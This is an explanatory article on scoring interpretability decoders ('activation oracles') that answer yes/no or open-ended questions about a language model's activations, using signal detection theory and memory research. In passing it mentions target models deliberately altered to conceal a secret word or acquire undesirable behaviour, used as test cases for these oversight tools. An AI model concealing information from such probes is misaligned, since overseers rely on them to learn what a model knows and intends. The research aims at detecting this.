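# Yes/no and open-ended questions about a language model's internals: why the answers differ and how to score them

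## How a model's activations are questioned, and how a yes/no answer is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token. These vectors are the model's activations, and the model computes its next word from them. Anything it has detected in the text and is about to use, such as the language or the writer's mood, must therefore be represented in the activations in some form. This information is hard to find because the numbers aren't labeled.

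Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside language models, has long relied on probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property in a model's activations. Each new property needs a new probe. A more flexible method has spread since 2024. Researchers train a second language model, the decoder, to take activations from the model under study, the target model, as input alongside ordinary text. They then ask the decoder questions in English. A question may be closed ("Is the model flattering the user?") or open ("What is the secret word?"), and the two kinds often lead to different conclusions about the same activations. Researchers need more evidence before they can treat one answer as true of the target model and the other as a mistake, because the decoder's answers also reflect tendencies it learned in training. Plain accuracy, the usual count of right answers,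 does not separate those tendencies from information in the activations.

### From vectors to a prompt

The standard recipe comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. Suppose the text is a film review. A researcher runs the target model on the review and copies out the activations at a few tokens, say three of them, from layer 18. She then writes a prompt for the decoder that names the layer, sets down three question marks as placeholders, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The decoder processes this prompt like any other text up to the end of its second layer. There the software adds the three copied vectors to the decoder's own activations at the three placeholders, by the rule

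h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the i-th vector from the target model, hᵢ is the decoder's activation at the i-th placeholder, and h′ᵢ is the sum that the decoder carries forward into its third layer. The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing vᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ then gives it the same length as hᵢ, which is why the injection is called "norm-matched". This lets the decoder accept vectors from any layer without separate tuning, even though activations differ a good deal in size from layer to layer. However, the decoder never receives the original length of vᵢ, so any property that the target model encoded only in a vector's length would be lost.

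Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting the placeholder with the vector instead of adding the vector to it. During training, the decoder's activations at the placeholders then grew 20-fold when they injected after the first layer and 100,000-fold after the second. Adding with matched lengths fixed this. The injection strength is still somewhat arbitrary. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) doubled it and saw a small overall gain, although their score on a test for invented details rose from 79% to 85%.

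From the third layer on, the decoder processes the placeholders like any other tokens. The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, which helps it read the target's vectors, and it writes its answer word by word, as any chatbot does. This is convenient, but it leaves doubt about what the answer describes. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work gives the example of a target model that has registered several details about a user but never combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. A capable decoder might combine them itself, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the target model had inferred the user was Irish.

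### How decoders came to be trained this way

The earliest methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, involved no training. They insert an activation into an ordinary copy of the model and let the copy describe it. The results are brittle because the copy's early layers were not trained to handle vectors from the middle of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, presents fine-tuning as the remedy for this mismatch. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) established fine-tuning in *LatentQA*.

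To get questions with known answers, Pan and colleagues put an instruction in front of a prompt, such as to behave like a pirate, and let the target model compute its activations. Another language model then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The decoder learned to produce the answer from the activations and the question. For part of the data, they gave the decoder only the activations of the text after the instruction, because otherwise it could learn only to read off the word "pirate". In the version of the paper published in 2026, they report a dataset of 16,732 examples, covering goals, personas, and facts planted in the prompt.

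In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training for the same task. They called the result an activation oracle, a decoder trained on many kinds of question about activations, and were mainly interested in questions unlike any in the training data. They trained oracles on four target models, then applied them to altered copies of those models that concealed information or had acquired an undesirable behaviour. They did not train the oracles on activations from the altered copies.

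In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third design, in which the user asks no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One receives an activation under a fixed prompt and describes it in a few short passages. The other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is accurate, and in the published systems the rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals. This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, but the user cannot steer the description towards what she wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned some of their describers on the LatentQA data, which turned them into decoders that answer questions.

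### What the training consisted of

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, and the mix helps explain many of the oracles' later answers. Of these examples, 600,000 are text prediction, in which the oracle receives one or more activations and must produce the words that came just before or just after them. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true, a review is negative, or a sentence is in the present tense. The remaining 64,000, taken from LatentQA, are questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation).

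Three fifths of the training rewards the decoder for recovering nearby text. A decoder can then answer other questions by paraphrasing the text it recovers, a confound that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. Only the 64,000 examples, about 6% of the total, resemble the questions an investigator would want to ask about a model's character or aims. This small part seems to have a disproportionate effect. When Bauer and colleagues replaced it with their own conversational questions and changed nothing else, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310 (where 0 is chance), the largest gain from any single change they tried.

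The yes/no training questions are about the text, never the intentions of the model reading or writing it, so "Is the model flattering the user?" is well outside that training. Karvonen and colleagues made sure that each task had roughly as many "yes" as "no" answers, so if an oracle leans towards "no" on new questions, the proportions in its classification data are not the reason. The training also included no way of declining to answer. The oracles never learned to express uncertainty, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, and will often answer when they have little evidence.

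### One set of activations, three questions

Among the altered models in the oracle experiments are some that play the game Taboo. Each gives hints towards one secret word and never states it. Suppose that the word is "moon", and that a researcher has collected activations from such a model. She can question them in three forms:

- yes/no: "Is the secret word 'moon'?"
- forced choice: "Which of these is the secret word: moon, gold or cloud?"
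- open-ended: "What is the secret word?"

A yes/no question presents one hypothesis, and the decoder says whether it holds. A forced-choice question gives the decoder a list of candidates to pick from. An open-ended question gives no candidates, so the decoder has to produce the answer itself. The score a decoder would get by ignoring the activations also depends on the form of the question. It would get half of the yes/no questions right if half of them name the true word, and a third of the forced-choice questions right if each lists three candidates. Its score on open-ended questions can't be known in advance, because it depends on how often the true word matches the decoder's default answer, the word it tends to produce whatever activations it receives.

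Researchers use all three forms, often within a single study. Karvonen and colleagues asked an open-ended question about the secret words. For models that had learned the user's gender, they used a forced choice, telling the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female". On their held-out classification datasets, they asked yes/no questions. An oracle's scores on these tests can therefore differ because of the question form as well as the kind of knowledge tested.

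There is some direct evidence that a question's form matters by itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at different learning rates. The learning rate sets how strongly each example changes the decoder. In some cases, changing it moved scores on yes/no and open-ended tests in opposite directions. The target model was the same throughout, so changes in the information in its activations cannot explain this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted the scores of their question-answering decoders by up to ten per cent. Their example pairs an open-ended question, "Why did the assistant answer with this?", with a yes/no question, "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

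Open-ended answers are also harder to score than yes/no answers, because a person or program has to judge whether each one matches the correct answer. In one test, Pan and colleagues asked their decoder an open-ended question about the persona that a hidden prompt had imposed, then had GPT-4 choose the most likely persona based on the decoder's replies. The result therefore depended partly on GPT-4's judgment.

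### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Yes/no answers are the easiest to count, but they are often scored badly. The standard remedy is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the early 1950s and psychologists soon adopted to study perception and memory. Accuracy records only whether an answer was right or wrong. Signal detection theory also records how it was right or wrong, as *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a paper on taste tests, explains. It separates cases where the trait is present from cases where it is absent, and calculates a rate for each group. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of present cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of absent cases that get one.

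The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, and that the answerer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. Present cases yield more evidence on average, but the amount varies within both kinds of case, and the two ranges overlap. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 for absent cases and mean 2 for present cases, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 0.5, the answerer says "yes" to 93.32% of the present cases and 30.85% of the absent ones. Raising the criterion lowers both percentages. The percentage for present cases can rise while the percentage for absent cases falls only if the curves overlap less.

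To get from the two rates back to the curves one needs the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Thus z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), measures sensitivity as the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the answerer cannot tell present from absent. The second, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the answerer is reluctant to reply "yes" and negative when it replies "yes" too readily. In the illustration, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, a mild bias towards "yes".

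Suppose now that a laboratory tests two decoders, B (for biased) and C (for centred), on the same 100 present and 100 absent cases.

| | "Yes" to present cases | "Yes" to absent cases | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder B | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 57.5% | 0.80 | +1.24 |
| Decoder C | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

C is clearly more accurate than B, but B has slightly higher sensitivity. B's sensitivity is z(0.20) − z(0.05) = −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80, and its criterion is −(−0.84 − 1.64)/2 = 1.24. Because this criterion is high, B needs a lot of evidence to answer "yes". It therefore misses 80 of the 100 present cases, which lowers its accuracy. If its criterion were at the midpoint of the same two curves, B's accuracy would be about 65.6%, slightly higher than C's.

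B's lead of 0.03 is well within the sampling error, which is about 0.3 for a difference like this with 100 cases of each kind. This suggests that the two decoders extract about the same amount of information from the activations, and that the whole 7.5-point gap in accuracy comes from B's threshold for answering yes. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't remove the effect of the threshold, since it gives B 15 points and C 30. Stanislaw and Todorov list this corrected score, along with accuracy, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

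The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1. For example, a decoder that never answers "yes" has a hit rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half a "yes" to each count and one case to each total. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of human perception, applies it to false-alarm rates of zero. With this correction, a decoder that answered "no" to all 200 cases would get a d′ of 0 and a c of about +2.6. Only the c is informative, because a criterion that high hides any separation there may be.

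### Every criterion at once

More fundamentally, d′ is free of bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers can test this with graded answers but, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, not with yes/no answers alone. To get graded answers from people, an experimenter has to ask them to rate their confidence, because only they have access to the evidence they weigh. With a decoder, the researcher can read the scores directly. Before it outputs a word, the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for every word it might output. The difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" serves as a graded answer even when the decoder always outputs "No".

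With graded scores, one can set the criterion anywhere after the scores are collected. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion is lowered, from a level where no case counts as a "yes" to one where every case does. It runs from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. The curve for a decoder without information follows the diagonal, and the curve for a good decoder bows towards the top left. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random present case gets a higher "yes" score than a random absent case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

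A decoder can have a high AUC even when its accuracy is only 50%. In an invented example, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is −0.9, −2.6 and −3.8 for three present cases, and −2.9, −4.0 and −5.5 for three absent ones. Every difference is negative, so the decoder answers "No" all six times and gets half of them right. But the present case has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a present and an absent case, so the AUC is 0.89. The scores order the cases almost perfectly, and the threshold for answering "Yes" is too high. Choosing a better threshold requires some cases whose true answer is known.

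An open-ended question has no decision threshold to adjust. The decoder selects from all the words it could produce, so a low score for the right word may mean only that another word had a higher probability.

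## What detection theory predicts for each form of question

Competition among words lowers the score on an open-ended question by a calculable amount. Suppose the activations of the Taboo model whose secret word is "moon" give the decoder some evidence for every candidate word. The evidence for each word follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for wrong words or d′ for the secret word. If d′ is fixed at 1.5, scores range from 86% to about 1% depending on the form of question, even though every form draws on the same information.

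### One strength of evidence, many scores

Start with yes/no questions, half of which name the secret word and half a wrong one. An unbiased decoder puts its criterion midway between the two curves, at d′/2. Let Φ ("phi") be the function that undoes z: it turns a position on the bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it. The evidence for the secret word then exceeds the criterion with probability Φ(d′/2), and the evidence for a wrong word stays below it with the same probability. Accuracy is therefore

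Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 77%.

In a forced choice between "moon" and "gold", the decoder compares the evidence for the two words and picks the larger. The difference has mean d′. Its variance is 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The decoder is right whenever the difference is positive, which happens with probability

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 86%.

This is also the AUC, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, because the AUC is defined by comparing one present case with one absent case. The forced choice is easier than the yes/no question because having only weak evidence for "gold" now counts in favour of "moon".

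With m candidates, the secret word has to beat m − 1 rivals. If the evidence for it is x, each wrong word falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the values that x can take gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The integral has no simple solution, but Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, found a good shortcut. The strongest of many wrong candidates also follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, so the integral is close to Φ((d′ − μ)/σ), with constants μ and σ that depend only on m. They tabulated these constants, and the error is at most a quarter of a percentage point. For 1,000 candidates μ is 3.24 and σ is 1.06. In other words, the luckiest of 999 wrong words typically lies more than three standard deviations above the average wrong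 word, and a secret word with mean 1.5 rarely beats it.

| Form of question, at d′ = 1.5 | Score from guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, criterion at the midpoint | 50% | 77% |
| Choice between 2 | 50% | 86% |
| Choice among 4 | 25% | 70% |
| Choice among 20 | 5% | 38% |
| Choice among 100 | 1% | 18% |
| Choice among 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Choice among 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

An open-ended question can be treated as a choice among all the words the decoder might answer with, even though it doesn't list them. If there are 10,000 such words, a decoder that gets 77% of the yes/no questions right will name the secret word about once in a hundred attempts. Most readers of a results table would call that a failure, but it is a hundred times better than guessing. A large gap between yes/no and open-ended scores is therefore not evidence that the answers drew on different information.

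Eye clinics face the same problem on a smaller scale. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a tablet test of depth vision, compares a four-choice test with an older two-choice test. Both define a patient's threshold as the signal needed to get 75% right, and the four-choice test yields higher thresholds even if everything else is identical. Getting 75% right requires a d′ of 0.95 with two choices and 1.68 with four, according to Green and Dai's constants.

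R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function that runs the calculation backwards, computing d′ from the proportion correct and the number of choices, m. But nobody knows the m needed for open-ended questions. A score of 38% implies a d′ of 1.5 if the decoder was in effect choosing among 20 words, and 2.9 if it was choosing among 1,000. A decoder that has learned that secret words are always everyday nouns chooses from far fewer words than its full vocabulary.

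### How the numbers change when an assumption fails

These figures depend on three assumptions: the two curves are equally wide, the evidence for one word is independent of the evidence for another, and the decoder is not biased toward any word before it receives the activations. Any of them could be false for a language model.

Suppose that the evidence varies more for present cases than for absent ones, with a standard deviation of 1.67 instead of 1, while the means are still 0 and 1.5. A decoder that says "yes" to half of the absent cases would have a d′ of 0.90, and one with a stricter criterion, which says "yes" to only 5% of them, would have a d′ of 1.56. d′ is supposed to stay the same when only the criterion changes, but here it does not. The unequal spread also affects the forms of question differently. The score in a two-way choice falls from 86% to 78%, while the score among 10,000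 candidates rises from 1% to about 8%, because the wider distribution includes a few cases with evidence strong enough for the decoder to name the secret outright, even though the evidence in the rest is weak.

Independence can fail in two ways. One raises scores on comparisons between words, and the other lowers them. First, some activations may raise the evidence for every word. Comparing words cancels this shared rise, but in a yes/no question about one word it looks the same as real evidence. If half of the variance is shared, the two-way score rises to 93% and the score among 20 candidates to about 60%, but the yes/no score stays at 77%. Second, activations that support "moon" probably also support "night" and "planet". Against a rival whose evidence has a mean of 1 instead of 0, the two-way score is only 64%. So choosing from "moon, gold, cloud" is an easier test than choosing from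 "moon, sun, star".

A preference among words does the most damage to open-ended answers. Suppose that a decoder chooses among 20 words and that one of them, "apple", starts with a lead of 3 standard deviations whatever the activations contain. When the secret is another word, the decoder names it about 12% of the time, compared with 38% without the lead, and answers "apple" about 77% of the time. Like the criterion in a yes/no answer, the lead is a constant that determines how much evidence the decoder needs before it says anything else. The information about "moon" is still there, because adding a constant to a word's score does not change the order of that score across cases. "Moon" would still tend to score higher on activations from the model that hides it than on activations from other models.

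In neuroscience, *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) formalizes this account for an animal that must report at which of several places a stimulus appeared, or not respond if there was none. The model gives each place its own criterion. The animal chooses the place where the evidence exceeds the criterion by the largest margin, and does not respond if the evidence falls short everywhere. A separate yes/no model for each place would not work, because the evidence may exceed the criterion at two places at once and the animal can report only one. In simulations, sensitivity estimates that ignored biases toward particular places were systematically wrong. The method needs trials without any stimulus to show where the animal responds when it is guessing. For a decoder, the equivalent would be activations from a model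 that has no secret word.

### Four predictions

Together, these calculations yield predictions that a researcher can check on any decoder.

- **Moving the criterion changes yes/no accuracy and leaves the AUC alone.** At d′ = 1.5, accuracy is 77% when c is 0, 68% when c is 1 and 55% when c is 2. The AUC is 0.86 throughout.
- **A short list of candidates raises accuracy.** Going from 10,000 candidates to four should lift the score from 1% to 70%. Guessing alone gives 25% on the shorter list, so the rise is no sign that the decoder has found more information.
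- **Errors on open-ended questions cluster on default answers.** If preferences among words cause the errors, the same few wrong words should recur across target models, and should also appear when the activations contain no secret at all.
- **The number of candidates alone cannot put an open score far above the yes/no score.** With two candidates, a forced choice beats an unbiased yes/no question by at most about eight percentage points, whatever d′ is. Every additional candidate reduces that lead.

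The last of these is the most useful for diagnosis because it can rule out a bias toward answering no. Suppose a decoder names 80% of secrets correctly from 1,000 possible words. Its d′ must be about 4.1, and an unbiased decoder with that d′ would get 98% of yes/no questions right. If it gets only 55%, a criterion above 3 could explain the drop, but the AUC would then still be close to 1. If the AUC is also low, that bias is not the explanation. Evidence shared between words may have made the yes/no answers less accurate, or the yes/no question may make the decoder use less of the information in the activations.

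### Can the criterion move by itself?

These predictions assume that sensitivity and criterion are separable in a language model. Studies testing this assumption used models answering questions about text rather than decoders reading activations, so they are only indirect evidence about decoders. But a decoder is a fine-tuned language model, so it would be surprising if its answers followed simpler rules than those of other language models.

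*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure sensitivity and criterion separately. It starts with two models that have nearly the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely calls the tool (c = +0.76) and the other calls it on most occasions (c = −0.64), so they need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

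Criteria from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each has its own mix of easy and hard cases. Dong and colleagues therefore built 1,880 questions in which a rule computes the amount of evidence. Each question describes an object in some state and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. The rule counts how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the object. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the score is positive. To the answers of each of 44 open models they fitted the curve

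P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))),

where ΔU is the score. The slope a measures sensitivity. The crossing point τ is the score at which the fitted chance of a "yes" reaches one half, and it serves as the criterion. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 were reluctant to say "yes". Sensitivity behaved like an ability: it rose with model size within most families, and it correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four outside benchmarks.

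Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion. In five models they found the direction in activation space that separates a model's own "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and added it to the activations while the model ran. On the tool-calling test this moved all five models' criteria towards acting, in one model from +0.39 to −0.13, and changed accuracy by at most four points. This result is weaker than it looks, because they chose each model's steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, which partly guaranteed that d′ would stay stable. The shift was also not always specific to the chosen direction, and only four of the 16 models they eventually steered passed all their checks.

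Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while a went from 0.47 to 0.55, which is within the margin of error. On benchmarks not used in the training, the criterion moved in the same direction in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. The AUC, available on five of the benchmarks, stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had been too ready to act, accuracy mostly held steady or fell, in one case by about ten points. These results are close to an ideal case of the first prediction. Ordinary training on the correct answers, by contrast, both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion.

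Changes in wording give a similar but noisier result. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions (versions trained further to act as assistants) whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts. Reversing the order in which the prompt named the two answers moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16, with no consistent direction in d′. Stating a base rate also mainly changed c. Judging by its title, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals, where unsafe requests are the present cases and refusing counts as "yes". Although the average shift in d′ was much smaller than the shift in c, it is large compared with many of the differences between decoders that researchers would like to interpret.

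### Temperature and fluency

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature controls a language model's criterion. Temperature sets how random a model's word choices are. The software divides the logits by it before converting them into probabilities. Cacioli registered in advance the prediction that raising the temperature would shift the criterion and leave the AUC unchanged, as changing the rewards for hits and false alarms does in experiments with people. He asked three models of seven or eight billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence in each trial was the average log-probability of the word pieces in the model's answer. Correct answers counted as present cases and incorrect ones as absent cases.

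The prediction failed. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion shifted, from about −2.9 to −1.4 at the widest, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set. The registered margin for "no change" was 0.016. Accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the higher AUC did not mean that the models knew more. Higher temperatures spread out the log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. They also changed the answers being judged, whereas changing the reward in a hearing test leaves the tone the same.

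This matters for decoders that answer in free text. It matters less for yes/no questions scored from logits, because temperature divides every difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by the same number, which leaves their order, and hence the AUC, unchanged. If the researcher samples the yes/no answers instead, a higher temperature adds noise, moving the probability of each answer towards 50% and lowering the measured sensitivity.

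Cacioli also found that log-probability is a poor stand-in for evidence of correctness. He compared the log-probability each model assigned to the correct answer with the log-probability it assigned to its own wrong answer. In most conditions the correct answer scored lower, and the sensitivity was about 0. When he replaced the model's own errors with randomly chosen wrong answers, the sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. He attributes these results to fluency, because a model's own errors use its natural phrasing while the reference answers come from elsewhere, so log-probability measures familiar phrasing as well as truth.

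Selection would produce part of this effect even if the phrasing were the same. A wrong answer that the model gave is the highest-scoring of many wrong answers, and the highest of 999 scores lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A correct answer with a d′ of 1.7 to 3.4 should score about the same as that wrong answer or lower. Whatever share of the effect comes from selection, if a decoder answering an open-ended question scores its own wrong word above the right one, that is weak evidence that the right word is missing from the activations.

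### Where the fit is poor

The same experiments contradict the simple theory in several ways, the first being the shape of the curves. In all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. On the trivia questions, the ratio of the standard deviation for incorrect answers to that for correct answers was between 0.52 and 0.65 for the two instruction-tuned models, compared with a ratio of about 0.8 in studies of human memory. The example above with a standard deviation of 1.67 corresponds to a ratio of 0.6, so distortions of that size are realistic. When the spreads differ like this, a d′ computed from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is hard to compare between two decoders with different criteria, but the AUC does not depend on the shape of the curves.

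Detection theory did worse at converting between forms of question. Cacioli gave the models 2,000 of the questions again with four options each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.39 in the open task, from which the theory predicts about 67% correct with four options. It chose correctly 97.5% of the time, which implies a d′ of 3.31. The options were too easy, and near the ceiling a small change in accuracy makes a large difference to d′. The scoring program also marked many correct open answers as wrong. More fundamentally, the open task measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, while the four-way task measured how well the model picks out the right answer. The theory's formulas connect forms of question only when the same evidence underlies them.

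The direction of the second prediction did hold. The base version of Llama-3-8B got 80.4% right with four options and at best 59.2% without options. The four-option score implies a d′ of 1.91. If we accept that value, 59% corresponds to a choice among about 13 candidates. This rough figure suggests that a well-posed open question can leave only a small number of plausible answers, far fewer than the 10,000 in the table.

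Dong and colleagues found a different irregularity. Their models' answers depended on whether an action would help or harm, but hardly on how much. The typical rate of "yes" was 13% to 17% for all harmful actions, 40% for actions that left things no better, and 43% to 52% for all helpful ones. Detection theory predicts a steady rise instead. In nine of the 21 models the rate never reached 50%, so the criterion for those models is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, and its sign is more reliable than its size.

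A criterion measured on one set of questions also doesn't carry over to another. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ on the tool questions and c on an outside benchmark was close to zero for three of four benchmarks. The fourth correlation, 0.51, depended on three models. In the training experiment, shifts in the criterion transferred between benchmarks, but its starting position did not. A researcher who has measured a decoder's bias toward answering "no" about secret words therefore can't assume the same bias on questions about flattery.

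Apparent caution may also reflect a preference for answering "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the questions, for instance to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting. A model that requires strong evidence before acting should be reluctant to act under both wordings, while one that prefers "no" should be reluctant under the original wording and too ready to act under the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria measures the evidence requirement, and half the difference measures the preference for "no". For Qwen3.5-9B, the criterion was +3.37 with the original wording and averaged about −2.7 with the reversed ones, which gives an evidence requirement of only 0.3 and a preference for "no" of 3.0. Four of the 16 models tested showed this pattern, and the other 12 remained reluctant to act after correcting for the preference for "no".

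Some of the models in Laubrock's study scored below chance. On newspaper texts, the post-trained version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, which means that texts by people got higher "AI" scores than texts by AI. No criterion can explain this, because a bias raises or lowers all the scores together and cannot reverse their order. The information was present in the activations, since linear probes on them separated the same texts with a median d′ of 2.66 across models. The models' answers relied on features such as long words, which in one of the other text collections were more typical of the human authors. A decoder with the same problem would have an AUC well below 0.5, and choosing a better threshold would not help.

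## Words that people and language models recognise but cannot name

Detection theory assumes that an answerer uses the same evidence whatever the form of the question. As early as the 1960s, memory experiments gave psychologists reason to doubt this by showing that the wording of a question also affected how much of their stored information people could retrieve.

### Available but not accessible

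*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) is the classic demonstration. Tulving and Pearlstone played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. Each list named a category before the words that belonged to it, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the students had to remember only the words. In the test, half of each class got a blank answer sheet and half got one with the category names printed on it. The difference was largest for a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 16 words on average with blank sheets and about 35 with the category names.

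Since both groups had heard the same recording under the same conditions, they must have had about the same number of words in memory when the test began. The students with blank sheets therefore still had many of the words they failed to write down. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available (present in memory) but not accessible (retrievable with the cues given). Lucky guesses cannot explain why the category names helped. On one list, where the names helped much less, students who saw them wrote 3.1 more words. Only 0.16 of these should have been correct by luck, judging by how often people name each word when asked for a member of its category, but the number of correct words rose by 1.7.

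On lists with two or four words per category, students who weren't given the category names forgot more whole categories. But once they had recalled one word from a category, they recalled as many of its words as the other group did, 2.32 on average. Accessibility also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row, and recalled only about half the words on all three attempts.

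Tulving and Pearlstone chose category cues over a recognition test because a recognition test supplies the word. The person only has to say whether it was on the list, and may be able to do that with less information than it takes to produce the word. Similarly, a decoder that correctly answers "yes" to "Is the secret word 'moon'?" doesn't show that the activations hold enough information to produce "moon". A closer parallel to the category cues would be an open question with a hint, such as "The secret word is something in the night sky. What is it?"

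### When people recall what they failed to recognise

One reason recall is usually harder than recognition is that many candidates compete. Another, according to generate-then-recognise theories, is that a person recalling a word must first bring candidates to mind and then check each one for a sign that it was on the list. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the candidate, so the person only has to check it. The simple form of the theory implies that people can recognise every word they can recall.

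Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, showed that people can fail to recognise words they can recall. Sixteen students learned 48 pairs such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT until, twice in a row, they could give the second word of every pair when shown the first. They then looked through 96 words, half of them second words from their own list, and ticked the ones they had learned, with no time limit. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled, and wrongly ticked 0.87 of the 48 others. These rates give a d′ of 3.4 and a c of +0.4, so the students were a little reluctant to tick, but even with an unbiased criterion they would have missed about two words. Tulving concluded that recall can beat recognition only when the two tests provide different cues, as they did here, where TOOTH was a better cue for ACHE than ACHE was by itself.

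Tulving and Thomson reported a much larger effect in 1973. People studied words beside weakly related cues, such as "water" beside "whisky". Later they saw strongly related words, such as "lake", and wrote down whatever came to mind, which often included "water". They then marked the words they remembered studying. They recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written, but recalled 63% of the studied words when they saw the original cues again. Many people had therefore failed to recognise a studied word they had just written, then recalled it from its original cue.

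The effect also occurs outside recently studied lists. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, Muter (1978) gave 54 students 32 surnames, half of which belonged to famous people, and asked them to circle the famous ones. He then gave a first name and a short description of each famous person and asked for the surname. The students had failed to circle 53.4% of the names they later recalled. A stricter criterion in the recognition test may account for about half of this effect, but not all of it. Muter argued that the criterion was not a problem, partly because the students made more false alarms in recognition than wrong guesses in recall. However, they circled 46.6% of the names they could recall and 9% of the names that were not famous, which gives a d′ of 1.26 and a c of +0.71. With the same sensitivity and an unbiased criterion, they would have missed about 27%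 of the recallable names.

The size of the effect follows a regular pattern. Tulving and Wiseman had collected 40 conditions from 12 experiments and found that the results lay close to the curve

P(recognised | recalled) = P(recognised) + ½ [P(recognised) − P(recognised)²].

For example, if people recognise half of all the words, the curve predicts that they recognise 62.5% of the words they can recall. The simple generate-then-recognise theory predicts 100%. Muter's results for surnames fell close to the same curve.

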